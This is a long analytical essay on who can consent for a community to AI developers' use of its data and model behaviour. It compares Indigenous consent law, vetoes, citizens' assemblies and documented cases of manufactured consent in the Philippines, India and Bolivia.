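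In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that a person becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group, even though nobody elected or appointed them. A person can have this role without seeking it or even knowing about it. Because a marginalised group may have no other way to be heard, Salkin does not dismiss such representatives as impostors. But she argues that they owe the group duties, such as consulting its members and welcoming their criticism.

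One of her main examples is Booker T. Washington, the educator whom many white Americans treated as the spokesman for Black Americans after his 1895 speech in Atlanta. W. E. B. Du Bois, the sociologist and civil rights leader, objected that Washington owed much of his position to this outside approval and that it helped silence his Black critics. An AI developer that quotes one Sikh guest at a meeting as evidence of what Sikhs want likewise makes a representative of someone who had agreed only to give an opinion.

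COMPITCH also gained much of its influence from outsiders, in this case campaigners and journalists. Its warning still deserved attention because it identified people whom the village agreements had overlooked. A developer can reasonably act on a warning from someone with little formal standing, since at first it only has to look into the problem. Someone who gives permission needs a stronger mandate, because they are giving away something that belongs to people who may never have heard of them.

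### Does resembling a group give anyone authority over it?

A demographic sample has another kind of claim to speak for a community, based on its resemblance to the population. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes the French politician Mirabeau, who in 1789 compared a representative body to a map drawn to scale. Such a sample can help someone decide how an AI system should behave, but having one doesn't give them the right to make that decision for the community.

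The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued similarly in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that resemblance concerns what representatives are like, not who authorised them to act or who can hold them to account. For example, a woman's identical twin may agree with her about almost everything, but that doesn't authorise the twin to sign a lease for her.

Chance can also determine what a representative panel decides. Suppose that 52 per cent of a community supports a proposal and an organiser draws a panel of 101 members at random. If the members vote as they already think, the panel will reject the proposal about a third of the time. Two panels drawn this way will reach opposite decisions in roughly 45 per cent of cases, even though both resemble the community equally well. If resemblance gave a panel authority, both decisions would be binding. In practice only one counts, because someone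 with the power to appoint a panel chose that one.

British Columbia tried this in 2004, when its government asked a citizens' assembly to consider a new voting system. The organisers drew one man and one woman from each electoral district. The draw produced no Indigenous members, so they added two. The assembly recommended a new system by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the change, short of the 60 per cent the government required, so the old system stayed. The assembly was supposed to mirror the voters, but it backed the new system almost unanimously while more than two-fifths of them voted against it.

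Supporters of assemblies can reply that the members had spent months studying the question and most voters had not. That may well make their judgement better. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the more the members learn, the less they think like the people outside the assembly. Their informed view is a good reason for others to reconsider, but those people have not made the decision themselves.

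The samples that AI developers recruit have a weaker claim to speak for a community than the assembly did. The survey company in Anthropic's 2023 experiment did not give every American a chance of selection, and no community had elected the participants or appointed them under its customs. A national sample also leaves out most small peoples. The 574 federally recognised tribes have about two million citizens, some 0.6 per cent of the US population. A perfectly proportional sample of 1,000 Americans would include six of them, so at least 568 tribes would have no citizen in it.

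A larger sample from one people would be more useful. If 80 per cent of its members disliked a default that their council had approved, the council ought to explain itself, and members might want to replace it. The developer would still need the council's decision or another procedure that the people accepts.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, wants ordinary people to help decide what AI is for. Her first essay on the plan is dated 4 August 2026 (Noema, *Hélène Landemore*). In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with an online consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because they already reach hundreds of millions of people. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, and people would then discuss it online. Finally, local and national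 assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, change or replace the draft.

Landemore acknowledges that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy" because chatbot users may not be representative of humanity. The models that summarise their answers could also distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* in which some of 25 leading models expressed values more secular or individualist than those of any society. But she argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out.

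That comparison is a stronger argument for making a start than for binding anyone in the meantime. American women had to obey laws made under the Constitution for about 130 years before an amendment guaranteed them the vote. Landemore's plan avoids much of this objection because no court could enforce the result. She expects the result to gain influence slowly, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as governments and campaigners invoke it.

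In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a later essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Landemore (2026) gives an assembly a different job. Rival companies and governments might all prefer to slow down but fear that the others will race ahead, so each needs assurance from a witness that all of them trust. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot fill that role. Landemore and Tang instead propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

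For questions that concern everyone, choosing people by lottery seems a better starting point than a company's internal review. No existing body has a mandate from humanity, and a lottery at least keeps the company from choosing its favourite critics. It works much less well for a particular community. In a global assembly of 1,000 people, the speakers of a language with 100,000 speakers would have about a one in 80 chance of getting a seat. Landemore would break down the consultation's results by region, which could show that Africa and Europe disagree about data but not how the many peoples within each region differ.

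Other proposals are clearer about where a panel's power would come from. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests that citizens drawn by lot choose a small set of model constitutions and that the US government award contracts only for models that follow one of them. Companies would comply because a large customer can set its terms, so the panel would not need to claim that it had consented for anyone. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly review whether institutions acted legitimately. It might examine, for example, whether a developer had approached the right council, which requires good judgement but not the authority to sign for the community.

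Most assemblies also dissolve once they have reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics than to such temporary panels. Permanence matters for consent because somebody has to notice if the developer breaks its promises. A tribal council can still complain two years later, but a temporary panel will have disbanded, so the consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues imagine would need a permanent body to monitor compliance with the terms.

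### Communities without institutions

Some communities have no council to ask. Romani speakers, for example, live in many countries and speak many dialects. Organisations such as the International Romani Union speak for Roma internationally, but there is no Romani government, and most speakers have never voted for these organisations' leaders. Nobody can consent for such a group under Weijer and Emanuel's test.

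A developer can still get permission to use particular things from whoever can grant it. For example, a radio station can license its archive if the people on the recordings agreed. The developer can also consult several organisations about the model's general behaviour, including ones that disagree with each other, and publish what each said. It should describe this as consultation. If it found one friendly association and announced that Romani speakers had consented, it would be claiming that the association had a mandate no speaker had given it.

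Scattered groups can also build an institution. The Sami in Norway elected their first parliament in 1989, although many of them live far from the traditional Sami areas. Adults can join the electoral roll if they consider themselves Sami and if they or a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent spoke Sami at home. A language group could use similar rules to elect a body that decides how AI models may use its recordings. But the Sami Parliament followed decades of political organising and needed an act of the Norwegian parliament. A group spread over 20 countries would have no single legislature to pass such an act.

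## Can a community refuse, and does the refusal hold?

If a company finds the right council and the council refuses, whether the project stops depends on who may override the refusal and on what grounds. Lawyers usually frame this as whether free, prior and informed consent amounts to a veto, and the main authorities disagree.

### Is consent a veto in law?

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples avoids the word "veto". In its 2018 study, it argued that arguments about a veto undermine the idea of consent, and it described a refusal as something that should convince the other side not to risk going ahead. But it also considers consent necessary whenever a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or land. A state that proceeds without consent enters a "legal grey area" and must prove that overriding the people is necessary and proportionate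 to the human rights objectives of society as a whole. Anaya, whom the study quotes, has written that profit and government revenue are not valid objectives for this purpose, which would make many large mines hard to justify.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions on the land of the Saramaka, whose ancestors escaped from slavery. The court held that the state had to consult the Saramaka early about development on their territory, with the aim of reaching agreement. For large-scale projects with a major impact there, it also had to obtain their consent. The court did not define "large-scale" precisely, so a state can still argue that a project is not large enough to require consent.

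Canadian courts make the government's duty depend on the strength of a people's claim to the land. If the people has not proved title, the government must consult it, which can mean anything from giving notice to letting the people take part formally in the decision. The Supreme Court held in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014) that once a people has proved title, the government must get its consent or justify going ahead without it. To justify going ahead, the government must show a compelling and substantial objective, limit the people's rights as little as possible and keep the harm in proportion to the benefit. No court has decided whether the Wet'suwet'en hold title, so they are in the weaker position.

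Canada's 2021 act to implement the UN Declaration might have changed this. Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin community, tested the act by challenging a planned nuclear waste landfill at Chalk River, Ontario. The community could cite some of the Declaration's firmest wording, because Article 29, on hazardous materials, is one of the two articles that make consent a condition.

In 2025 the Federal Court set aside the nuclear regulator's approval of the landfill and ordered more consultation. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the court treated the Declaration as an "interpretive aid" to the existing duty to consult. But the court also held that consent is not a veto. Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) says Indigenous peoples instead have a "right to a robust process".

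The judge relied on Anaya's 2009 report, which denies that Indigenous peoples have a "general 'veto power'". The Expert Mechanism cites the report's next paragraph to support its view that measures with significant, direct impacts require consent. The two readings are compatible if "general" means that a people cannot block every measure that affects it but can block the most harmful ones. The judge acknowledged that consent may be required in some circumstances, but concluded that even the strongest form of the duty to consult does not amount to a veto.

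On 16 October 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal restored the approval, and Kebaowek lost even the robust process. Mach reported in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (2026) that the judges held that the 2021 act provides a framework for implementing the Declaration and does not itself bring the articles into force. Where Canadian law conflicts with the Declaration, Parliament has to resolve the conflict in consultation with Indigenous peoples. Until it does, the regulator may follow the existing law on consultation.

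That may not last. Kebaowek turned to the Supreme Court in November, according to First Peoples Law (2026). The court has already agreed to hear *Gitxaala v. British Columbia*, in which a provincial appeal court ruled in 2025 that British Columbia's own act gives the Declaration immediate legal effect. The Supreme Court of Canada lists Kebaowek among the many participants in that case.

Even a people that wins in court may gain only further consultation. In June 2026 a British Columbia judge found that the province had not properly consulted the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation before declaring a gold mine "substantially started", which spared the mine a new environmental assessment. As Chiang reported in *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation* (2026), the judge gave the nation 90 days to make its case and told the ministry to reconsider. The ministry could still reach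 the same conclusion after hearing from the nation.

In 2026 the same appeal court upheld a ruling that the environment minister had acted unreasonably in issuing a permit for the Chalk River landfill under the Species at Risk Act, according to Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2026). Canadian law thus gave the landfill's opponents stronger legal grounds in the protection of species than in the refusal of the people whose territory it was.

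Industry bodies have tended to promise that companies will try to get consent. *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* (2022), from the business and human rights think tank IHRB, notes that guidance from the World Bank and the International Council on Mining and Metals tells companies to "work to obtain" consent. IHRB considers that this guidance falls short of international law. A company can follow it and still build a mine after a community refuses. Companies don't have to use every permit a government gives them, so they can respect a refusal even if we accept the industry's best defence, which is that weighing a people's interests against everyone else's is a job for elected governments, not companies. The UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for business, advises its members not to proceed without consent.

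All these authorities want someone to seek agreement. They differ over what happens if a people still refuses after a fair process.

| Authority | When consent is required | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court, *Saramaka* | Large-scale projects with a major impact on the people's territory | The state may not go ahead |
| UN Expert Mechanism | Projects with a significant, direct impact | The state may go ahead only if it proves necessity, and profit does not count |
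| Canada, title proved | Any use of the land | The government may go ahead if it can justify doing so |
| Canada, title not proved | Not required, but the government must consult | The government may go ahead after adequate consultation |
| "Work to obtain" wording | The company must try to get it | The company may go ahead if it made a genuine effort |

Whether a refusal would hold also matters when a people says yes. The Expert Mechanism reports that First Nations in Canada signed benefit agreements for 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, sometimes for projects they did not want but believed they could not stop. An agreement is weak evidence of what a people wants if the mine would have opened without it.

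Figures from Colombia support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The country held about 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed three projects in ten, yet 95 per cent reached "favourable outcomes". The opposition and outcome figures come from different submissions to the Expert Mechanism, which did not explain for whom the outcomes were favourable. If they cover the same projects, at least five in six of the opposed projects ended "favourably". Some peoples may have agreed after winning changes, but others may have been overruled.

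### Twelve villages in Niyamgiri

The best-known refusal that held took place in the Niyamgiri hills in Odisha, eastern India. The Dongria Kondh, a people of about 8,000, worship Niyam Raja, a god whose home is the hills. Vedanta, a mining company then listed in London, had built an alumina refinery below the hills and wanted the bauxite on top. Its partner was the state government's mining corporation. In 2010, India's environment ministry refused permission to clear the forest, and the state corporation challenged the decision in the Supreme Court.

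In April 2013 the court sent the question to the *gram sabhas*, assemblies of all the adults in a village. Under the Forest Rights Act of 2006, they were to decide whether the villagers had rights in the hills that the mine would infringe, including the right to worship there. A judge would observe the meetings. The ministry would then make the final decision, taking the assemblies' decisions into account.

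The state government chose which villages to ask, picking twelve near the mine site out of more than 100 in the hills. The national ministry for tribal affairs objected that every village with a claim should have a hearing, and campaigners suspected the state of choosing villages where it hoped to win. All twelve assemblies rejected the mine that July and August, and the environment ministry refused permission again in January 2014.

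The result is more convincing because the side that wanted the mine chose the villages and still lost every vote. But the procedure was poor, because if the twelve had said yes, the other villages would have lost a sacred hill without being asked.

Niyamgiri also does not show that a refusal can stop a determined government. The assemblies' decisions went to a ministry that had already turned the mine down once. The state's mining corporation did try to reopen the matter in 2016 by asking the Supreme Court to order new assemblies, but the court declined. Vedanta kept its refinery and brought in bauxite from elsewhere. In 2023 it won the auction for a deposit at Sijimali, another range in the region, where different villages have had to contest mining from the start.

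### A veto written into statute

Traditional owners in Australia's Northern Territory can refuse mineral exploration without relying on a sympathetic ministry. Aboriginal people hold about half of the territory's land under a federal law, the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976, and a company that wants to explore for minerals on that land needs their consent. It applies through a land council, a statutory body that represents the owners. The council may consent only if it is satisfied that the owners understand the proposal and agree to it as a group. If they refuse, the company normally has to wait five years before it can apply again.

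The statute also limits the veto. The Governor-General can override a refusal by proclaiming that the national interest requires exploration, though no government has used this power. Parliament exempted the Ranger uranium mine from the veto, although the Mirarr, the traditional owners, opposed the mine. Since 1987, owners have been able to refuse only at the exploration stage. If they agree to exploration, they can negotiate the terms of a later mine but cannot stop it, so they have to decide when they know least about what the company will find.

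Owners have vetoed many applications and agreed to many others. At Koongarra, beside Kakadu National Park, the French company Areva wanted to mine uranium worth billions of dollars. Jeffrey Lee, the senior traditional owner, refused for years, although the mine could have made him rich. He asked for the land to become part of the park, and in 2013 it did. His refusal became permanent only then, because a company could previously have asked again every five years.

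Companies have opened large mines on Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory under the act, despite the common fear that vetoes prevent all development. This happened because owners who can refuse can also bargain. The act's method is unusually simple. It specifies the activity, the land, the people who decide and the body that records their decision, and a licence is invalid without that record.

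### The projects where nobody asked

A community can refuse only if someone asks for its consent. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) requires its clients to obtain consent in the circumstances set out in Performance Standard 7, and NomoGaia, a human rights research group, checked how often they did. Salcito (2021), in *“Missing Peoples” at IFC*, counted 47 projects between 2012 and 2020 that IFC had flagged for possible effects on Indigenous peoples. IFC nominally applied the standard at 29 of them and publicly documented one consent agreement.

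An earlier NomoGaia report, Salcito's *FPIC at the IFC* (2020), found a slightly higher number, up to four projects with a documented process that communities had accepted. IFC says it holds the agreements but will not publish them, so outsiders cannot confirm the number. Either count is small, given that at least 19 of the 29 projects met one or more of IFC's own conditions for requiring consent.

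The 2020 report also lists the reasons given for skipping consent, and several contradict each other. In India, one project left out Indigenous households because they had no title to their land, while other projects left them out because they had individual titles. Oil exploration in Paraguay was considered too early a stage for consent because its effects would be temporary, and a highway in India was considered too late because the damage predated IFC's funding. Consent was skipped for a solar park because it affected only two Indigenous households, and in Vietnam because there were supposedly too many different groups to give any of them special protection.

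Those 29 may be only a fraction of the projects that should have qualified. Salcito identified 502 projects in rural or undeveloped areas where the public record did not rule out the presence of Indigenous peoples, and judged that at least 125 could put Indigenous peoples at risk. IFC replies that it rarely invests in projects that affect Indigenous peoples. The estimate of 125 is rougher than the count of 29 because NomoGaia worked from public documents and satellite images, which can show a village beside a port but not whether the port harms it.

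The consent requirement gave these communities little protection because the company seeking the loan usually made the first assessment of whether it applied. An AI developer could avoid seeking consent in the same way if it promised to seek it "where a community is significantly affected" but decided for itself which communities were.

### How binding are the AI schemes?

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published a scale for judging such promises. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them of their objections. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism because people can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Citizens first gain real power at partnership,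 where they share decisions with officials, and they gain more at the top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein counted a citizens' veto as a form of delegated power.

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to AI. At level 0, an authority such as a company decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process informs its decision. Higher levels depend on how far the result binds the authority and, eventually, whether the process can choose which subjects it takes up. At level 5, the democratic system holds the power outright.

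The developers' schemes rank low on both scales. OpenAI's collective alignment study is consultation, at level 1. Participants shaped some wording, but OpenAI could set aside what many of them wanted during its internal review, and did so twice. Meta's forums are also at level 1. Anthropic's 2023 experiment is harder to grade because the public's statements largely determined the rules of a research model, which is more than consultation, but had no binding effect on Claude, the product people use.

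Anthropic's 15 named reviewers closely fit what Arnstein called placation, in which authorities hand-pick advisers and remain free to judge their advice. The reviewers may have improved the text, but Arnstein was measuring power, and they have none if the company is not persuaded. Because the company chose them itself, the arrangement is at level 0 of the other scale.

The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues imagine would rank higher, because companies would have to explain any departure from their decisions. They would reach delegated power only if the law required companies to follow those decisions. Te Hiku Media's control of its own archive counts as citizen control, and it is the only one of these arrangements in which a refusal has reliably stopped anything.

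Neither scale was designed to measure refusal, and neither measures it well. Northern Territory owners may have no part in designing a mine and still be able to prevent it. A community could sit on every committee a developer sets up, and so rank high for partnership, but have no way to stop a release. The owners' position is better for a people that mainly wants to be left alone.

### What could a refusal stop?

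A community would need to tell an AI developer whether it was refusing the use of its data, a rule, a feature or a whole deployment, because different people could enforce each refusal.

| What the people refuses | Who could enforce the refusal | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its data | The people itself, if it holds the only copies; otherwise a court, under a licence or copyright | Copies already online or in earlier training data |
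| A rule in the model specification | The developer; a court, if there is a contract; a large customer | Behaviour that the model learned without the rule |
| A feature in one language | The developer; a court or regulator, if the law covers the feature | The model's general knowledge of the language |
| A deployment | A national regulator; the people's own government, on its own premises | Other developers' models, and use elsewhere |

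Refusing to share data is the easiest refusal to enforce, because the community only has to keep the recordings to itself. Once copies circulate, the law helps less. In the European Union, copyright holders can opt their works out of text and data mining, but a traditional story usually has no copyright holder, and the anthropologist who wrote it down may own the rights to the book.

A people that objects to a rule in a model specification depends on the developer's goodwill, because the developer can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Suppose instead that a developer signed a contract with a council, promising in return for recordings that its model would not retell certain stories. The council could test the model and sue if the developer broke the promise. If the model told a forbidden story in 1 per cent of attempts, 300 independent attempts would produce at least one with a probability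 of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300). Volunteers could run that test in an afternoon. The contract would have to state how often the model may fail, because no developer can honestly promise that it never will.

A separate feature, such as a synthetic voice that speaks one language, is easier to withdraw than anything a model has learned in general training. The developer can switch it off, and everyone can hear that it is gone. In May 2024, OpenAI paused one of ChatGPT's English voices without a court order, within days of public complaints that it resembled the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product and had hired lawyers. A language community that couldn't attract as much publicity would need a firmer basis for demanding withdrawal, such as a clause in the agreement under which it supplied the recordings.

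Switching off a voice would also take it away from the speakers who liked it, and the model could still write the language. Withdrawing the voice would resolve a community's objection to outsiders imitating its elders, but it would do very little about an objection to the model's bad grammar.

Only governments have stopped whole deployments. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023, until the company gave users more information and more control over their data. The authority could do this because it had legal power over a large market. A tribal government can bar a chatbot from its schools and offices, but it would have to persuade a national regulator to restrict the same chatbot in the next town. Models that anyone can download are even harder to stop, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

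Timing affects all four. A refusal can come long after a project has started. In 2025 the Xinka of Guatemala refused a silver mine that had opened years earlier and that the courts had since suspended. A developer whose system already has paying users has more reason to resist a refusal than one whose system is still a draft.

### Would many vetoes leave no permissible behaviour?

One objection to letting every community veto what a model says is that the model could then say nothing. For example, one group may insist on its own name for a disputed holy site, another may refuse to accept that name, and a third may object if the model mentions both. There are mathematical limits on how much blocking power a decision rule can give out before such conflicts become unavoidable.

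What happens after a refusal matters more for AI than for mining. When a people refuses a mine, the hill stays as it was, but a chatbot has no equivalent default. If someone asks it about a holy site that two communities call by different names, it can use one name, use both, or decline to answer, and each of these is something a community could veto. A veto over AI behaviour therefore has to come with a stated fallback for what the model does after a refusal. Otherwise the developer chooses the fallback and can make refusal as unattractive as it likes, for instance by withdrawing the model's support for the community's language.

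Limiting what each veto covers prevents most conflicts between vetoes. In the Northern Territory, many groups of owners hold vetoes, which seldom conflict because each covers only the group's own land. Vetoes over a people's own recordings, restricted stories and medical knowledge would work in much the same way. Even if a thousand peoples each withheld their ceremonial songs, a model could still discuss many other subjects. Where peoples share a story, as neighbouring villages in Chiapas shared their knowledge of plants, their vetoes would overlap and they would need a joint procedure.

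The holy site is different because it belongs, or may belong, to more than one community, and because outsiders have a legitimate interest in knowing about it. The developer should consult all sides and take responsibility for the answer rather than give any community a veto.

Even a well-defined veto needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose a people has forbidden a model to discuss a poisonous plant used in its ceremonies, and a parent writes that a child has just eaten some. The model should say that the plant is poisonous and tell the parent to call for help. The Canadian test for overriding a people with proven title to land suits this case quite well. Saving a child is a compelling objective, and the model can pursue it without describing the ceremony, so its answer limits the people's rights as little as possible. A developer that wanted to describe the ceremony because users found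 it interesting would fail the test.

In Canada, however, the government has to convince a judge that its reasons are compelling. A developer that applied the test to its own product would be judging its own reasons, much as IFC's clients assessed whether they needed consent. The people and the developer could instead name an arbitrator in their agreement and list in advance the emergencies in which the model may speak.

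## How is consent manufactured, and how can it be recognised?

If a people can stop a project by refusing, whoever wants the project has a reason to manufacture consent. Some of the best-documented cases come from the Philippines, India and Bolivia, where the law requires officials to ask Indigenous peoples first. Those laws made a record of agreement valuable, and in each country somebody produced a record that many of the people concerned rejected.

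### Choosing who signs

The Philippines' Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 sets a high standard by defining consent as the consensus of all members of a community, reached under their own customary law and without outside manipulation. According to *Assessing Free and Prior Informed Consent (FPIC) implementation in the Philippines* (2013), a study for the German development agency GIZ, no government agency may grant a concession on ancestral land until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples certifies that the community has consented. The commission is itself a government body, attached to the Office of the President.

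The Subanon of western Mindanao hold Mount Canatuan sacred. TVI, the Philippine subsidiary of a Canadian mining company, arrived there in 1997 with a government agreement to mine 508 hectares. Jose "Boy" Anoy, the local *timuay*, or chief, opposed it. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's *Of tribal leaders and dealers* (2008) reports that a disputed election in November 2001 gave the local Subanon association new leaders. Anoy said the Subanon who took part lived outside the ancestral domain and were not eligible. The government then created a Council of Elders as a compromise, drawing its members from the old leadership and the pro-TVI faction.

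The council signed an agreement with TVI. Anoy's supporters called it a fake, according to *Philippine tribe wins official status in mining struggle* (2008) on Mines and Communities, a website critical of the mining industry. The website also reported that the commission had organised the 30-member council with TVI's support, and that one woman who said she sat on the council admitted she lived elsewhere and was in Canatuan only to work with the company.

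An environment official said that the government had let TVI go ahead despite the split because the quarrel was between the Subanon themselves. But the government had involved itself by designing a council, so it could not fairly give that as a reason for staying out. TVI argued that the law did not require consent, because its mining agreement was older than the 1997 Act, and that it had signed with the Subanon as a gesture. If so, the signatures added nothing to its legal right to mine and mattered only as evidence of Subanon support, which Anoy disputed.

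Residents also came under pressure. PCIJ cites a campaign group's interview with Josie Gonzaga, a longtime Canatuan resident. TVI's guards offered her 175,000 pesos to leave, then 250,000, and she refused both. At a later meeting she was told to join the association, take the money and sign a waiver, or go without the card that residents needed to pass TVI's checkpoints. TVI said it was building a new community for people who lost their homes, and that it had formed the guard force after an ambush killed several employees.

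The Subanon had their own way of settling who represented them. In 2004 the Gukom of the Seven Rivers, their highest judicial body, told the commission to declare the council void. TVI began producing gold and silver that July. Anoy took the case to the UN's racial discrimination committee in 2007, and the committee wrote to the Philippine government because the problems "seemed to call for immediate attention" (CERD, 2007). The commission's regional office did not agree to recognise the traditional leaders until November 2008.

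TVI recognised Anoy in August 2009. In *Siocon Tribal Leaders Reunite For Good* (2009), its public affairs staff described the ceremony as the end of almost a decade of conflict among the Subanon, and quoted several Subanon who looked forward to the benefits of mining. Inquirer News' *Canadian mining firm agrees to atone for violations against local tribe* (2011) reports that the company performed a ritual of atonement in May 2011 and agreed to pay a penalty. The Gukom had set the penalty in rolls of cloth for each cubic unit of damaged land, measured by the span of Anoy's outstretched arms. By then, according to Mines and Communities' *Canadian company TVI submits to Philippine tribal justice* (2011), mining had more or less levelled the mountain.

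Some Subanon clearly wanted the mine. But the government decided how many of them would sit on the council, so the council's signature does not show what the Subanon would have decided by their own procedure.

### Thirty-four Philippine cases

Failures like the one at Canatuan happened elsewhere too. By the end of 2010 the commission had issued 309 certificates, and nobody had checked how communities came to agree. GIZ's researchers studied 34 cases, half of them connected with mining. They picked some cases at random and others for their unusual histories, so the results are not national rates.

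In eight cases the community's consent was not free. In about twelve more, people agreed without enough information to make a sensible decision. Only 14 case reports described the consent as freely given. In nine cases the company had started work before it asked for consent.

Organisers often held meetings outside the community, which kept likely opponents away. Some signatories had no authority to sign, and some did not know what they were signing. Several agreements never went back to the community before the signing. One signing took place in another province, which people could reach only by large boat. The researchers recorded serious allegations of coercion and kidnapping there.

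Another method was to combine the votes of two communities. Suppose that one village votes 80 to 20 for a mine and its smaller neighbour votes 40 to 20 against. The combined vote is 100 to 60 in favour, which overrides the second village's refusal. This works only with majority voting, which many communities now use instead of the consensus that the Act describes. If a decision needs consensus, adding a second village can add objectors but cannot outvote them.

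The commission's 2012 guidelines addressed some of these problems, but it has since approved a revision that could bring others. Under the 2012 rules, a community had no strict deadline for holding its assembly and then up to two months to build consensus. For a large project, the 2026 revision would allow 10 days for the assembly and 30 for consensus, and for a small one, 4 and 7 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Philippines Revised Guidelines Threaten Indigenous Rights* (2026). Under the revision, the commission could also certify that a project lies outside ancestral land without visiting the site. A people that cannot complete its customary procedure in 30 days would have to adopt a faster one, and in some cases the revised guidelines specify the format.

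### Adding consent after the meeting

The Parsa coal block lies in Hasdeo Arand, a large forest in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh. RVUNL, a power company owned by the state of Rajasthan, won the block in 2015 and later hired the Adani group to mine it. The law required the consent of the *gram sabhas*, the same kind of village assembly that rejected the Niyamgiri mine. RVUNL had documents showing this consent, but in August 2021, 50 residents complained that the assemblies had never discussed mining.

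The Chhattisgarh State Scheduled Tribes Commission, a statutory body, investigated for three years and announced its findings in November 2024. Mongabay India's *Chhattisgarh tribal body says consent for mining in Hasdeo Arand was forged* (2024) describes them. In January 2018, the village assemblies of Salhi and Hariharpur approved agenda items 1 to 21, on matters such as roads and water pipes. Somebody added item 22, on mining, after the meetings ended. The secretary of the village council admitted, in front of villagers and officials, that the item had come from a government rest house.

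The commission also found that somebody had raised the attendance figures from 150 to 450 in Salhi, from 95 to 195 in Hariharpur and from 132 to 482 in a third village, Ghatbarra, increasing the total from 377 to 1,127. Company and district officials had pressed village leaders to sign the mining proposal, but the leaders had refused. The commission recommended that the authorities cancel the clearance and hold new assemblies within 15 days.

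RVUNL rejected the findings, saying the question was before the courts and no court had criticised the permissions. It also said the same commission had set the allegations aside in 2023 after an inquiry by the district administration, according to Drishti IAS's *Rajasthan Questions Findings on Parsa Mine Clearance*. The company is right that the commission can only recommend and that no judge has confirmed the forgery. But the 2023 inquiry is weak support, because the commission later accused district officials of taking part in the pressure. The commission also says RVUNL's representatives asked for ten days to reply and never did. When Mongabay India published its report, no new assemblies had met, and workers had already felled trees in the block.

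A similar complaint arose in neighbouring Odisha, where the state mining corporation used seven identical village resolutions to support its bid for 853 hectares of forest. *It's A Steal*, from the People's Archive of Rural India, recounts that Gopinath Naik's signature appeared in English on one of them, but he told a reporter that he had never studied English and signs in Oriya. At Niyamgiri, by contrast, a judge observed every assembly, so nobody could have added an agenda item later without contradicting the judge.

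### A question that turned conditions into a yes

In Bolivia, government teams did hold meetings, but people dispute what they asked and how they counted the answers. In 2010 the government approved financing for a road through TIPNIS, a national park and Indigenous territory, without consulting the three peoples who live there. After a long protest march, parliament banned the road in October 2011 and declared the territory "intangible", meaning untouchable. Less than four months later it passed another law ordering a consultation on whether to keep the ban. The teams toured the territory from July to November 2012.

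In the 2012 TIPNIS consultation, officials asked communities whether TIPNIS should stay intangible, what environmental safeguards it needed, what development they wanted, and what conditions the road should meet. *What's wrong with the 2012 TIPNIS consultation?* (2017), a blog post that draws on the government's final report, explains that officials counted a community in favour of the road if it named any condition under which it would accept one. They counted about six communities that wanted Indigenous authorities to choose the route, and two others that said yes to a road but not through the middle of TIPNIS.

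The first question had a similar fault. Teams told communities that "intangible" meant they could not fell trees, hunt, fish or farm, although the decree that implemented the ban allowed traditional uses. A family that lived by fishing therefore had a reason to vote against the law that kept the road out.

The teams also brought gifts. FIDH's *Bolivia* (2013) reports the findings of a mission from the Catholic Church and two human rights groups that visited the territory just after the consultation. Officials had offered projects in 16 communities, including a generator, 150 dairy cows and a school in San Pablo. El Carmen del Coquinal had already been promised a school, and when residents asked why the money had stopped, officials told them to approve the road. None of the communities that met the teams had received an adequate explanation of the road's effects, and they had no independent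 advisers.

The two counts are far apart.

| | Government | Church and human rights observers |
|---|---|---|
| Communities covered | 58 consulted; 11 more refused to take part | 36 visited, of which 19 said a team had consulted them |
| Accepted the road | 55 | 3, plus 3 with conditions |
| Did not accept it | 3 of those consulted | 30 |
| Choice of communities | Communities in the territory, including the settlers' zone | Mainly communities thought to oppose the road or the consultation |

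The mission chose mainly opponents, as FIDH acknowledges, so the observers' 30 out of 36 is not an estimate of opinion across TIPNIS. But this bias cannot explain why the two counts conflict. By the government's figures, at most 14 of the 69 communities had not accepted the road (the 11 that refused to take part and 3 of those consulted). If the 30 communities that told the observers they rejected it were all among the 69, the government had counted at least 16 of them as accepting. Some may have changed their minds within weeks, but a simpler explanation is that the teams recorded conditional answers as acceptance. Members of some communities also said that officials had written down the opposite of what they said.

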